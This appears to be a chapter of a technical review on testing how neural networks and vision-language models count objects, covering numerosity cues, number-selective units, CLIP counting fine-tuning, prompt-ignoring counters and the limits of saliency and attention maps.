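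The design leaves total outline length largely intact as a cue to number. According to the same formulas, this length is proportional to *Sz*^¼ × *N*^¾, so it grows about 2.8 times from 8 dots to 32. An experimenter who suspects that a network measures edges also needs to test it on images with constant total outline length.

In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) used the design to test 40 people and 144 networks that had learned the statistics of dot images without number labels. Each had to choose which of two images had more dots. In some pairs, size and spacing both favoured the image with more dots, and in others at least one of them favoured the image with fewer. The researchers then used regression to estimate how strongly number, size and spacing each affected the choices.

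After one pass through the training images, the networks' choices followed total outline length more closely than number. After 200 passes, number had the strongest influence. Number also influenced people most, but size or spacing affected 35 of the 40. In *The Role of Visual Information in Numerosity Estimation*, Gebuis and Reynvoet (2012) likewise found that visual properties influenced people's estimates even when no single property predicted the number. A small bias is therefore poor evidence that a network has no grasp of number, though it could matter a lot to someone who needs an accurate cell count.

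The arrangement of the objects also needs testing. Park and Huber built a simple untrained model whose total response depends mainly on the number of dots. Its response was about 6% lower for irregularly spaced dots than for regularly spaced ones, 3% lower when the dots formed groups, and almost 6% lower when they varied greatly in size. People also underestimate the number of dots in these situations. A counting network with similar biases could count evenly spaced dots of equal size accurately and still undercount clumps of cells.

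### Counting letters that were not in the training images

Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, tested whether networks could count objects they had not been trained on. Each image contained one to five copies of the same letter on a noisy grey background. The team trained the networks on 100,000 images of the letters B, C, D and E, then tested them on new letters (F, G, H and J), new brightness levels, and both together. In a harder version of the task, the images also contained up to two copies of the letter A, which the networks had to ignore.

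The team compared an ordinary convolutional network with a design of its own, called a dual-stream network. These are the percentages of correct counts, averaged over 20 training runs, where chance is 20%:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Dual-stream network | Ordinary network, ignoring As | Dual-stream network, ignoring As |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the training kind | 99.9 | 99.0 | 99.9 | About 97 |
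| New brightness | 81.6 | 98.4 | 81.7 | 96.0 |
| New letters | 72.1 | 98.1 | 23.5 | 95.6 |
| Both | 63.0 | 97.1 | 25.5 | 95.5 |

The ordinary network's score of 99.9% did not predict how well it would do with new letters. When it also had to ignore the As, its accuracy on new letters was barely above chance.

The dual-stream network receives an image as a series of glimpses rather than all at once. Each glimpse is sharp at the centre and blurred further out, and comes with its coordinates. The pixels carry information about what is there, and the coordinates about where it is. A recurrent module combines the two and carries information from one glimpse to the next. Three glimpses of a B could come from three separate Bs or from one B seen three times, and the coordinates help to distinguish these cases. The coordinates are not enough by themselves, because a glimpse can land between two letters.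 During training, the network also learns to produce a map of where the letters are, and it calculates the count from this map.

To find out whether the coordinates or the pixels mattered more, the team trained versions of the network without one or the other. On new letters with new brightness, accuracy fell to 48.0% without the coordinates but only to 80.4% without the pixels. The second network received no part of the image, so the glimpse positions must reveal a lot about where the letters are. In an earlier version of the model, described in *Learning to count visual objects by combining “what” and “where”* (Thompson, Sheahan and Summerfield, 2023), the software aimed every glimpse near an item and made sure that each item received at least one. Unlike the ordinary network, the dual-stream network thus gets help finding the objects. The results show that location information helps a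 network generalise its counting much better, but not that a network can learn to find unfamiliar objects for itself.

Learning to produce a map of the letters also raised the ordinary network's accuracy on new letters with new brightness from 63.0% to 90.7%. This training is similar to Aich and Stavness's heatmap regulation, and the result is some evidence that training a network to locate objects can help it generalise. But when the network had to ignore the As, its accuracy with the same training rose only to 33.6%, and in the 2023 version the training brought no improvement.

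The main tests changed only the letters and their brightness, and the counts stayed between one and five. High scores for the dual-stream network therefore don't show how it would handle letters twice the size, or twenty letters.

### Circles, squares, triangles and rings

The classifier that Wu and colleagues trained on one to six white circles labelled only 45% of images of triangles correctly. Its average accuracy was 76% on squares and 22% on rings.

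Even the 22% accuracy overstates how well the classifier counted rings. It was right about six rings 99% of the time, but about one, two or three rings no more than 1% of the time. It consistently overcounted rings, and since six was its highest possible answer, it couldn't overcount six. Without the images of six rings, its accuracy was 6%. A table of how often each true number received each answer shows this problem, which an average over all the numbers hides.

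Accuracy also fell more for larger numbers. When the circles varied 50% more in size than in training, the classifier's accuracy was 96% for four circles, 67% for five and 55% for six. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* reports the same pattern in a network trained on 16 numbers from 1 to 30. A 50% increase in size variation reduced that network's average accuracy from 95.6% to 64.2%, and its accuracy was 88% for four objects but 36% for thirty.

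Wu and colleagues retrained their classifier on outline drawings of many shapes, with total outline length balanced across the counts. It then classified 94% of new drawings of this kind correctly. Its accuracy fell to 46% when they enlarged the objects by 50%, and to 36% when they shrank them by 50%. It labelled five enlarged objects as four 97% of the time, and three shrunken objects as four 90% of the time.

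Their explanation is that the classifier had learned to judge number from the size of the individual objects. If the total outline length is fixed, each object's outline must get shorter as the number of objects rises, so small objects predict a high count. Dividing the total outline length by the outline length of one object would give the count, just as dividing 1,600 by the area of one dot does.

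Wu and colleagues conclude that no choice of training images can force a network to learn what a separate object is. Their argument about covariance supports only the weaker conclusion that no single set of images removes both cues. A mixture of sets can make each cue unreliable by itself, but they report no network trained on such a mixture.

They also showed that convolutional networks can implement general counting rules. They designed one by hand with only 54 weights. It repeatedly strips pixels from the edge of each object until only one pixel per object is left to count, and it works for objects of any size or shape, as long as they have no holes. Ordinary training did not produce these weights, even when it started close to them.

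### The dispute over number neurons

A network might count unfamiliar objects if some of its units responded to number regardless of what the objects looked like. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported such "number neurons" in a network trained only to recognise objects. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* disputes this finding.

Nasr and colleagues used 336 images of 1 to 30 dots or other shapes, in three sets. In one set, the dots had random sizes and spacing. In another, the total area and density of the dots were the same for every number. In the third, the shapes varied, and the region enclosing them had a constant area. Each set had seven images for each number. They classed a unit as number-selective if its response differed significantly between numbers, with no significant difference between the sets and no significant interaction between number and set. Of the 37,632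 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met these criteria.

The critique repeated the search with more images. About 2% of the units qualified with 20 images for each number in each set, and none did with 80. With only seven images, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network qualified.

The critique is probably right that the small sample inflated the original figure, but chance responses to number are unlikely to be the main reason. At the 1% significance level, only about 1% of units that are insensitive to number should appear to respond to it. The requirement to respond equally to all three sets is much easier to meet by accident, because a unit meets it whenever the test fails to detect a difference, and a test with few images often misses real differences. Adding images exposes those differences and disqualifies the units. Many of the original units may therefore have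 responded to size, density or shape as well as number, which would still undermine the claim that they represent number in general.

Other researchers see number units in untrained networks as a discovery. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, found them after randomly shuffling a trained network's weights, and connected them to the number sense of newborn animals. Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, removed units that responded most to empty images, and the network became worse specifically at judging zero. This is better evidence than finding the units, because it shows that the judgement depended on them, but it covers only one number.

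Networks can also count without such units. In the critique's own counting network, about 60% of the units still qualified when tested with 100 images per combination, as long as the images were of the same kind as the training images. When the objects varied more in size, no units qualified, but the network still counted correctly on 64.2% of the images.

In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) studied this with computer-generated pictures of everyday objects, such as bottles and doughnuts. They trained some networks to count, some to recognise the objects and some to do both. In the training pictures, the objects were smaller when there were more of them, which kept the total area constant. One test set removed this link between size and number, and another used ten new kinds of object.

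Brandes and colleagues scored the networks from 0 to 1 with a measure that penalises both missed and false answers for each number. On pictures like those used in training, the networks that only counted scored 0.64, and those that also recognised objects scored 0.69. The reported averages imply that both types scored about 0.54 over the two unfamiliar sets, and new objects were harder than new sizes. Random guessing among the 16 possible answers would score about 0.06. The networks therefore generalised partially, and they handled the change in size much better than Wu's outline classifier did.

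Just 0.05% of units qualified as number-selective in the networks trained only to count, and 0.19% in those trained on both tasks. The networks trained only on object recognition had more, at 0.39%, but were poor at judging number. Brandes and colleagues suggest that patterns of activity across many units represent number. The low percentages do not show that individual units carried no information about number. The test used 1,000 images per number in each set, which was enough to disqualify units for even slight sensitivity to object size or type.

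### What has changed since the early tests

Recent work looks more at these patterns of activity. The preprint *Counting Training Creates Number-Biased Representations in Deep Neural Networks* measured how easily a simple linear model could read the number of dots, or their total area, from a network's internal values. Area was easier to read than number in an untrained network and in one trained on object recognition, but number was easier after a single training pass through a set of counting images. After counting training, number explained almost all of the variation along the main direction in which the network's responses varied (*r*² = 0.95), and area explained none of it (*r*² = 0.00).

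Training a network to count can therefore very quickly change what it represents. But the network may not use all the information that a linear model can extract from it, and a bias towards number on images of dots may not extend to other shapes. Wu's classifier was also trained on images in which total area was unrelated to number, but it still failed on triangles.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why tests should set cues against each other. The study compared an untrained network with one trained on ordinary photographs, using a linear classifier to read each network's responses. The two were almost equally accurate at choosing the image with more dots, at 84.5% and 85.4%. A clear difference appeared only on a harder task, which was to choose the image with the larger proportion of white dots among black and white ones,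 in pairs where that image had fewer white dots. The untrained network scored 49.9%, which is chance, and the trained one scored 60.6%.

Newer counting models also cover far more kinds of object than a classifier trained on white circles. *CountGD++* (2025) describes a model that counts the objects named in a prompt or shown in an example picture, and includes results for microscope images outside the model's training domain. These are selected examples, so they don't provide an error rate. The failures of 2018 and 2020 are still good examples of what to test for, but they aren't evidence of what current counters can do.

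### What a pass and a failure each show

Passing a test shows that the network's counting rule still works after a particular change, over the range tested. It also excludes any rule that would have failed the test. For example, a network that counts correctly both in images with equal total dot area and in images with equal dot size isn't relying on area or size alone, but it might still rely on the dots being round.

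Passing one test is weak evidence that a network will pass another. Wu's outline classifier handled many shapes but failed when they changed size. Training with a map brought Thompson's ordinary network to 90.7% on new letters with new brightness, but only to 33.6% when the images also contained As that it had to ignore. Even two changes of shape can have different results, as with squares and triangles. Changes can also interact, so if images from a new microscope differ in both brightness and cell size, the test images should combine both changes.

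The range of counts should be tested separately, with enough images of each count. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count* (2026) uses 20 generated images for each count from 1 to 19. Using the same number of images for each count prevents a model from scoring well by favouring a common answer. But with only 20 images, a score of 80% for one count has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. For a count regressor, the test should also include counts missing from the training labels, both between the labelled counts and above the highest one.

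A failure shows that the network's output depends on something that changed, but not why the network failed. It might not detect the new objects, or it might detect them and combine the evidence wrongly. A simple check is whether it can distinguish images with one new object from images with two. If it can't, the problem isn't confined to large numbers.

Results can also differ between networks of the same design. Thompson's ordinary network averaged 81.6% with new brightness, but the standard deviation over the 20 training runs was 17.7 percentage points. Retraining with a different random start could turn a good result into a poor one, so anyone planning to use a network needs to test that particular one, and test it again after retraining.

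### Using a map to find the cause of a failure

When a network miscounts, a saliency map can suggest which part of the image to investigate. Suppose Wu's classifier counts three triangles as four. The natural output to explain is the difference between its scores for "four" and "three", and the resulting map can be compared with one for three circles of the same area in the same positions. If the triangles' corners are much brighter than any part of the circles, corners may be adding to the count.

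Outline length could also explain the overcounting. For the same area, a square has 13% more outline than a circle, and an equilateral triangle has 29% more. Wu's classifier overcounted triangles more than squares, and a rule based on outline length would do the same if the shapes in the test images had similar areas. The map can't show whether the classifier relies on corners or outline length, because corners are part of the outline.

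If a classifier counts three triangles as four, testing it on ellipses can show whether the cause is the triangles' longer outlines or their corners. The experimenter replaces each triangle with an ellipse of the same area, stretched until its outline is also 29% longer than a circle's. If the classifier counts three ellipses as four, outline length is the more likely cause. If it counts them correctly, the experimenter can gradually round off the triangles' corners, keeping the area constant, and see when the count returns to three.

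A map with one score per letter would be more useful for the network that had to ignore As. To make it, the experimenter covers each letter in turn with background and records the change in the expected count. If covering an F doesn't change the count, the network may be treating it like an A or failing to detect it. If covering the F lowers the count by two, the network is giving it too much weight. These faults need different remedies, but both appear only as wrong answers in the accuracy score.

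When a network miscounts after a change in overall brightness, running it on the same image at ten brightness levels and plotting the counts is better than using a saliency map, which can't locate this kind of failure.

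## Models told in words what to count

A text-prompted counter takes an image and a written prompt, such as "apples", and estimates how many of the named objects the image contains. The same model can count apples, cars or birds without retraining. Unlike a cell counter, it can also fail by accurately counting objects other than those named in the prompt.

Many of these models use CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP's developers trained the two networks on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its own caption have similar embeddings. If *u* is the image's embedding and *v* the text's, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

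*s* = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The image network also computes features for each patch of the image, on a 14 × 14 grid in the version that *CLIP-Count* (2023) describes. CLIP discards these features, but a text-prompted counter keeps them and compares the prompt with each patch to make a rough map of where the named objects might be. In *VLCounter* (2023), a decoder network combines this similarity map with the visual features to estimate the count.

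Because the decoder also receives the visual features, it could learn to count whatever is repeated in the image and ignore the similarity map. Training does little to prevent this, because each photograph in the standard dataset, FSC-147, typically contains only one kind of object. The dataset has 6,135 photographs covering 147 kinds, and a model that ignored the prompt and counted the most common object in each photograph would be right about nearly all of them.

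### Captions with the wrong number

CLIP can also count without a decoder, if a researcher scores an image against several captions that differ only in the number and takes the best match as the answer. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues, 2023) found that the original CLIP was poor at this. The paper suggested that this was because captions seldom give an exact number when there are more than about six objects, and because the nouns in a caption are usually enough to match it to its picture.

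They therefore trained CLIP further on pairs of captions. One caption was correct, such as "three dogs", and the other had a wrong number chosen at random, such as "six dogs". If the picture's similarity to the correct caption is *s*₊ and its similarity to the wrong one is *s*₋, the counting loss for that picture is

*L* = −log[exp(*s*₊) / (exp(*s*₊) + exp(*s*₋))] = log[1 + exp(*s*₋ − *s*₊)]

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 0.69 when they are equal, and it falls as the correct caption's score rises above the other. Paiss and colleagues added the average of this loss to CLIP's usual loss, so that the model would keep its other abilities.

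They searched for training pictures whose captions contained a number word from "two" to "ten". They kept a picture only if that number matched an object detector's count of the kind of object it detected most often in that picture. After balancing, about 37,000 pictures remained for each number from two to six, but only about 7,000 for seven and 1,500 for ten.

For testing they built CountBench, a set of 540 pictures with 60 for each number from two to ten, and checked the pictures by hand. The model had to choose between nine versions of each caption, one for each number, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. These are the results for CLIP-B/32, one of the standard sizes:

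| Further training | Accuracy | Average distance from the true number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.67% | 1.53 |
| General pictures and captions | 32.94% | 1.44 |
| Filtered counting pictures, without the counting loss | 44.26% | 0.97 |
| Counting loss, with any caption containing a number word | 49.81% | 1.28 |
| Counting loss, with filtered counting pictures | 75.93% | 0.49 |

The filtering and the loss both helped, and the combination helped far more than either alone. Another model, BASIC-S, improved from 17.97% to 69.02%.

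### How the relevancy maps work

To see what the tuned model had learned, Paiss and colleagues drew relevancy maps using a method from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021). The method works on transformers, where each patch of the image has a token and another token comes to represent the whole image. In each layer, attention weights control how much information each token takes from the others.

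An attention weight can be large without affecting the output, so Chefer and colleagues multiply each weight *A* by the derivative of the output *y* with respect to it. They set negative products to zero and average over the heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights within a layer:

*Ā* = average over heads of max(0, *A* × ∂*y*/∂*A*)

A table *R* records how relevant each token is to every other. It begins with a 1 for each token's relevance to itself and 0 everywhere else. Each layer then updates it by the rule

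*R* ← *R* + *ĀR*

The finished map is the row of *R* for the whole-image token. Suppose patch 1 takes information from patch 2 in one layer, with *Ā* = 0.5. In the next layer, the whole-image token takes information from patch 1, with *Ā* = 0.4. Patch 1 then has a relevance of 0.4, and patch 2 has a relevance of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, although the whole-image token never took information from patch 2 directly.

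For the CLIP maps, the output *y* is the similarity between the picture and one caption. The difference between the scores for two numbers would be more informative, as with a count classifier, and the counting loss trains that difference. Setting negative products to zero can hide evidence against a caption, such as a sixth star when the caption says five.

In the printed examples, the tuned model's maps covered all the objects named in the caption, while the original model's maps mostly highlighted one. The number word in the caption also had higher relevance in the tuned model. Paiss and colleagues then paired a picture containing five stars with captions that gave different numbers. When the caption contained "five", the tuned model's map was concentrated on the stars, whereas the original model's map highlighted every kind of object in the picture. They concluded that the tuned model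 "does not exploit shortcuts or undesired content".

### Grids of nine

The maps are evidence against some shortcuts. When asked for "nine hearts", the original CLIP retrieved a picture of 11 hearts with a "9" printed on it. A map could reveal reliance on the digit because the digit is separate from the hearts. But the study used only a handful of examples, with no coverage score and no edits to the pictures. Its conclusion also extends to shortcuts in general, not just those that use cues outside the objects.

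Paiss and colleagues describe a cue in the objects. In both their training pictures and CountBench, higher numbers came more often with simple, flat collections of objects than with real scenes. Many of these collections were grids, especially for nine. A model that had learned to associate a 3 × 3 grid with "nine" would need to respond to objects all over the grid, so its map could cover all nine, as a counting model's would. The comparison between captions doesn't rule this out either, since a model that recognised a typical arrangement of five stars might also focus on them more when the caption said "five".

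Layout seems to affect the tuned model's counts. Some of the pictures it gets wrong show objects in a grid typical of a different number. Paiss and colleagues also trained an image generator that received its prompts through the tuned CLIP. When asked for nine objects, it was off by 1.06 on average, compared with 1.83 for eight and 3.47 for ten. They attribute the smaller error for nine to the grids in the training data.

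However, style alone can't explain most of the improvement on CountBench. Even if every picture of two to six objects were a real scene and every picture of seven to ten a flat collection, a model that recognised only the style and guessed among the numbers in that group would be right a fifth of the time for the five lower numbers and a quarter for the four higher ones, or 22% overall. To reach 76% from layout alone, the model would need to recognise typical arrangements for most of the numbers. It seems more likely that the tuned model learned something about number and also uses layout, but the maps can't show how much each contributes.

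A model could also connect a picture with a number by recognising a familiar group, without counting. CountBench includes the seven moai at Ahu Akivi on Easter Island and paintbrushes in "all seven colors of the rainbow". The model may not be good at this, since its failures also include captions that require prior knowledge. But here too, a saliency map would highlight the right objects.

Editing the pictures would test the layout cue. An experimenter could remove one object from a 3 × 3 grid and, in another copy, scatter all nine objects. A model that counts should answer eight for the first picture and nine for the second, whereas a model that relies on the grid would tend to answer nine for the first and get the second wrong.

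### A small replication and a test with circles

Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, tried to reproduce the improvement with far fewer resources. They found about 2,000 suitable training pictures, compared with roughly 200,000 in the original study. At least 30 of the CountBench pictures were no longer online, and Paiss and colleagues said company policy prevented them from sharing the files.

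CLIP-B/32 scored 27.5% in their tests without further training. After training with the original counting loss, it scored 22.59%, and its best score during training was 25.93%. Their most successful variant, which compared the correct caption with all eight wrong ones and gave more weight to rare numbers, reached 28.88%, which they present as an improvement on the 27.5% baseline.

That improvement could easily be chance. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 509 pictures, which would mean the best variant got 147 right and the baseline 140. Mestha and colleagues also tried 11 configurations, and 28.88% is the best result from any of them at any point in training.

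The replication doesn't refute the original result either. It had fewer than 20 training pictures for each number from seven to ten, and it used batches of 5 pictures where the original used 32,768. CLIP's usual loss compares each picture with the other captions in its batch, so a batch of five provides much weaker training. The replication shows that the counting loss isn't enough by itself. Mestha and colleagues reported no relevancy maps, so it is unknown whether a model that fails to improve at counting would still have maps that cover all the objects.

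In *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested nine versions of CLIP, with no extra training in counting, on pictures of circles in random positions, which removed the layout cue. Pictures with different numbers of circles had very similar embeddings, and for most of the models the number of circles made little difference to how well a picture matched the words "fewer" and "more". The words were also a problem, since "zero" was the number word most similar to both "fewer" and "more".

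Zhang and colleagues conclude that CLIP doesn't understand quantity. Their evidence from images doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a model trained on the whole web will give similar embeddings to any two pictures of circles on a plain background, and a small difference between embeddings may still carry information about number. A more revealing test would be to give the tuned model the same circles and have it choose between captions with different numbers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the tuned model, and Paiss and colleagues didn't test theirs on more than ten objects. Larger numbers are likely to be harder. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that models like CLIP and models that generate text both count small numbers better than large ones, in line with how often the numbers appear in their training data.

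### Asking for objects that aren't there

Even if the tuned CLIP has learned to count, it may not connect the number with the noun. The wrong captions used in training differed from the correct ones only in the number. The filter also kept only pictures in which the caption's number matched the count of the most frequently detected object, so the model could reduce its loss by counting the most common object and ignoring the noun. One test would be to pair a picture of five stars and three moons with captions that give different numbers of moons.

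In *Mind the Prompt*, Ciampi, Messina and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of test to text-prompted counters and found that one of them, CounTX, confused things as different as marbles and elephants. It gave higher counts for some absent objects than for the objects in the picture. In *Does it Really Count?*, Pacini, Ciampi and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to ten models to find out whether the models understand the prompt or just count whatever is salient, in the sense of drawing the human eye.

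In the negative-label test, a model must count each kind of object in the dataset that is absent from the picture, so the right answer is always zero. The normalised mean of negative predictions (NMN) is calculated by averaging the model's answers for each picture, dividing by the number of labelled objects present, and then averaging the results over all pictures. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that counts everything regardless of the prompt scores about 1.

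Suppose a picture contains 20 apples, and a model gives these answers:

| Prompt | Answer | Distance from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Apples | 18 | 2 |
| Cars | 12 | 8 |
| Spoons | 16 | 4 |
| Birds | 20 | 0 |

The answers for absent objects average 16, so the picture's NMN is 16/20 = 0.8. Pacini and colleagues also check whether the answer for the correct prompt is closer to the true count than the answers for absent objects are on average. Here the distances are 2 and (8 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4, so the picture passes, even though the model reported 20 birds. The share of pictures that pass is called positive class count nearness, or PCCN. Pacini and colleagues point out that a high PCCN isn't enough to show that a model ignores absent objects.

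The distractor test uses pictures with more than one kind of object. The team made some by stacking two FSC-147 photographs of different objects, and asked models to count the kind in the top one. They also collected MUCCA, a new set of 200 real photographs that each contain 2 to 7 kinds of object. Annotators marked 11,576 objects of 45 kinds with dots.

The total count can be misleading here. If a picture has three pears and three apples, a model could count the apples when asked for pears and still answer three. The team therefore divides each picture into quarters and compares the predicted and true counts in each one. Suppose that the true numbers of apples in the quarters are 6, 4, 0 and 0, and the model predicts 5, 5, 4 and 0. The matching part of the prediction is 5 + 4 = 9, the excess is 1 + 4 = 5 and the shortfall is 1. This gives

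precision = 9 / (9 + 5) = 0.64

recall = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90

Low precision means the model counts too much, often because it includes other objects. The method can still miss a swap between an apple and a pear in the same quarter.

### Results for ten counters

This table shows the average counting error on the FSC-147 test photographs, then NMN and precision on both datasets. The precision for FSC-147 comes from the stacked photographs.

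| Model | Counting error, FSC-147 | NMN, FSC-147 | Precision, FSC-147 | NMN, MUCCA | Precision, MUCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC | 21.41 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| CounTX | 15.92 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| CLIP-Count | 17.59 | 1.27 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| VLCounter | 17.02 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| TFPOC | 24.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| DAVE | 15.23 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
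| PseCo | 17.08 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0.38 |
| GroundingREC | 22.67 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| UPC | 15.82 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| CountGD | 15.95 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

On the stacked photographs, a model that counted every object perfectly but ignored the prompt would have an average precision of 0.5, if each photograph is the target as often as the distractor. ZSC, CLIP-Count, VLCounter and PseCo score between 0.49 and 0.53, and their NMN is above 1. The prompt seems to have very little influence on what these four models count.

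The ordinary counting error barely predicts this. GroundingREC has one of the highest errors on FSC-147 but the best precision on both datasets. UPC has the second-lowest error, yet on average it counts more absent objects than there are objects in the picture.

UPC also does well on the stacked photographs, with a precision of 0.80. It may be able to use the prompt to choose between the kinds of object in a picture, but not to tell when none of them match. If so, it would look reliable on the distractor test alone, but would still report pedestrians on a street that contained only cars.

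CountGD has the opposite weakness on MUCCA. It rejects absent objects better than any other model, but its precision is only 0.50 and its PCCN is 53%. It would get these results if it often counted other objects that are present. Suppose it counts all 43 objects in a picture of 40 cherries and 3 lemons whenever the prompt names either fruit, and answers zero for everything else. Its errors for the two fruits are 3 and 40, an average of 21.5. Its zeros for absent objects are also 21.5 away from the true fruit counts on average, so the picture fails the PCCN check even though the model rejected every absent object.

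DAVE would probably do worse in practice than its NMN of 0.08 suggests. Its designers assumed that the named object would always be present, and in the single-kind pictures the original version gives the same count for every wrong prompt. Pacini and colleagues changed it for the negative-label test. They first ran the model with the correct name, then kept a detected object only if it matched the test prompt at least 85% as well as that reference. Someone using DAVE to find out whether a picture contains any apples wouldn't know the correct name in advance.

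Pacini and colleagues also checked whether models are more likely to count the wrong objects when the prompt names something absent but close in meaning to what is in the picture. CLIP-Count, CounTX and VLCounter showed this tendency most clearly. UPC's errors depended less on similarity, which they interpret as greater robustness. But UPC's NMN on the same pictures was 1.07, so its errors may vary less because it counts nearly everything, whatever the prompt.

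### Why counters ignore the prompt

In *FocalCount*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) blame the training photographs that show only one kind of object, and also the usual loss. This loss squares the error at each point of the density map, so it penalises small errors on the wrong objects only lightly. If the model predicts 0.1 where the true value is 0, the squared error has a gradient of only 0.2.

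They add a cross-entropy term early in training, whose gradient at the same point is 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.1. They also give more weight to photographs that probably contain several kinds of object. With both changes, CLIP-Count's average error on the FSC-147 test photographs fell from 17.78 to 17.60. This improvement is very small, and it is weak evidence that the model now follows the prompt, because most of the photographs contain only one kind of object. The negative-label test would be a better measure of these changes.

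Another approach lets the user name objects to leave out. *CountEx* (2026) takes the exclusions as a separate prompt, and *CountGD++* describes training on mosaics in which each tile has labels for a different kind of object. Simply writing "apples, not oranges" may not work with a model based on CLIP. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* found that CLIP ignored negation completely, and was right about a negated object only when it failed to recognise the object.

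### What a map and an absent object each reveal

Suppose a model prompted to count apples answers 20 for a photograph of 20 apples, and its density map has one blob on each apple. The map would look the same whether the model had used the word "apples" or counted every object. Prompting it to count spoons in the same photograph tells these apart in one run, without a saliency method. An answer of 0 would show that the prompt matters, while 19 would show that it hardly does.

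If a model reports six spoons in a photo of apples, the density map for that prompt shows whether the six are on the apples or on the shadows between them, which the count alone can't show. A correct answer of 0 doesn't rule out the area shortcut, since a model could return 0 for spoons and still estimate the number of apples from their total area.

ZSC, CounTX, CLIP-Count and VLCounter output a density map, which shows where they place the objects without the need for a saliency method. TFPOC, PseCo, GroundingREC and CountGD produce outlines, boxes or points, which Pacini and colleagues turned into density maps by marking the centre of each detected object. CLIP outputs no map when it chooses between captions, so a researcher has to compute one to find out which regions mattered.

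A density map shows where the model counted an object, but explaining why requires another method. Covering parts of the image can show which pixels affect the density on that object. Subtracting the density map for the prompt "spoons" from the map for "apples" shows the effect of the words. If the model counts 19 for "spoons" and 20 for "apples", the difference adds up to 1. Where the difference is close to zero on an apple, the model gave that apple nearly the same density for both prompts.

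## Attention maps in vision-language models that answer counting questions

A vision-language model answers a question such as "How many dots are in this image?" in text, without marking the objects it counted. Researchers who want to know which parts of the image the answer came from often draw an attention map, which takes little extra compute because the model already calculates attention weights every time it runs.

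### Image tokens and attention heads

A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns them into lists of numbers called image tokens. The image tokens and the tokens for the words of the question form a single sequence, which a language model processes layer by layer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available model used in several counting studies, makes one image token from each 28 × 28 pixel square, so a 336 × 336 pixel image becomes 144 tokens.

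Attention heads move information between tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, or 784 in total. Each head computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well *i*'s query matches *j*'s key:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The weights for token *i* add up to 1, and the head's output for that token is a weighted average of the values:

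*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt. To draw an attention map, a researcher usually takes the attention weights from this token to the image tokens, averages them over some or all of the heads and layers, and colours each image patch by its average weight.

### What the weights leave out

An attention weight shows where a head may be taking information from, but the answer also depends on the values and on what later layers do with the head's output. If a head gives one image patch a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and the values that matter for the answer are 0.1 and 2 respectively, then the first patch contributes 0.08 and the second contributes 0.4. The first patch looks four times as bright on the map but has a fifth of the effect.

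A token's position also doesn't reliably indicate which part of the image its information comes from. The vision encoder and the earlier layers have already mixed information between patches, so a token for a blank corner may contain information about objects elsewhere.

Counting has a further complication, because a head computes an average and not a sum. Suppose each of *N* identical dots fills one of *T* image tokens. Dot tokens have the value *v*₁ and blank tokens have the value *v*₀. A head that divides its attention equally among the dots and ignores everything else outputs

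(1/*N*) × *N* × *v*₁ = *v*₁

which is the same for three dots as for six. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole image outputs

*v*₀ + (*N*/*T*) × (*v*₁ − *v*₀)

which changes steadily with the number of dots. The first head would draw a perfect map of the dots and pass on nothing about how many there are, while the second head's map would be blank. Real tokens also carry information about their positions and surroundings, so a head that attends only to the objects may still help with counting. But a sharper map isn't necessarily a sign of better counting.

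Gradient-weighted attention maps, such as the relevancy maps for CLIP, partly account for the value vectors and the later layers, but they still rely on gradients for a single image.

### Shifting attention towards the objects

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, measured attention and then changed it. They started with 50 images of up to 50 black circles on a white background. They then varied one property at a time while keeping the objects in the same places: the objects' shape, colour or texture, or the background's colour or texture. They also used up to five prompts for each image, ranging from a general request to count the objects to a request that described their colour, pattern and shape.

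Researchers drew gradient-weighted attention maps and Grad-CAM maps, and measured how much the bright areas overlapped with the objects. The overlap followed a similar pattern for images with fewer than 10 objects and images with more than 30, although counting errors were much larger with more than 30. A map could therefore look equally good in a range where the model counted well and in one where it counted badly.

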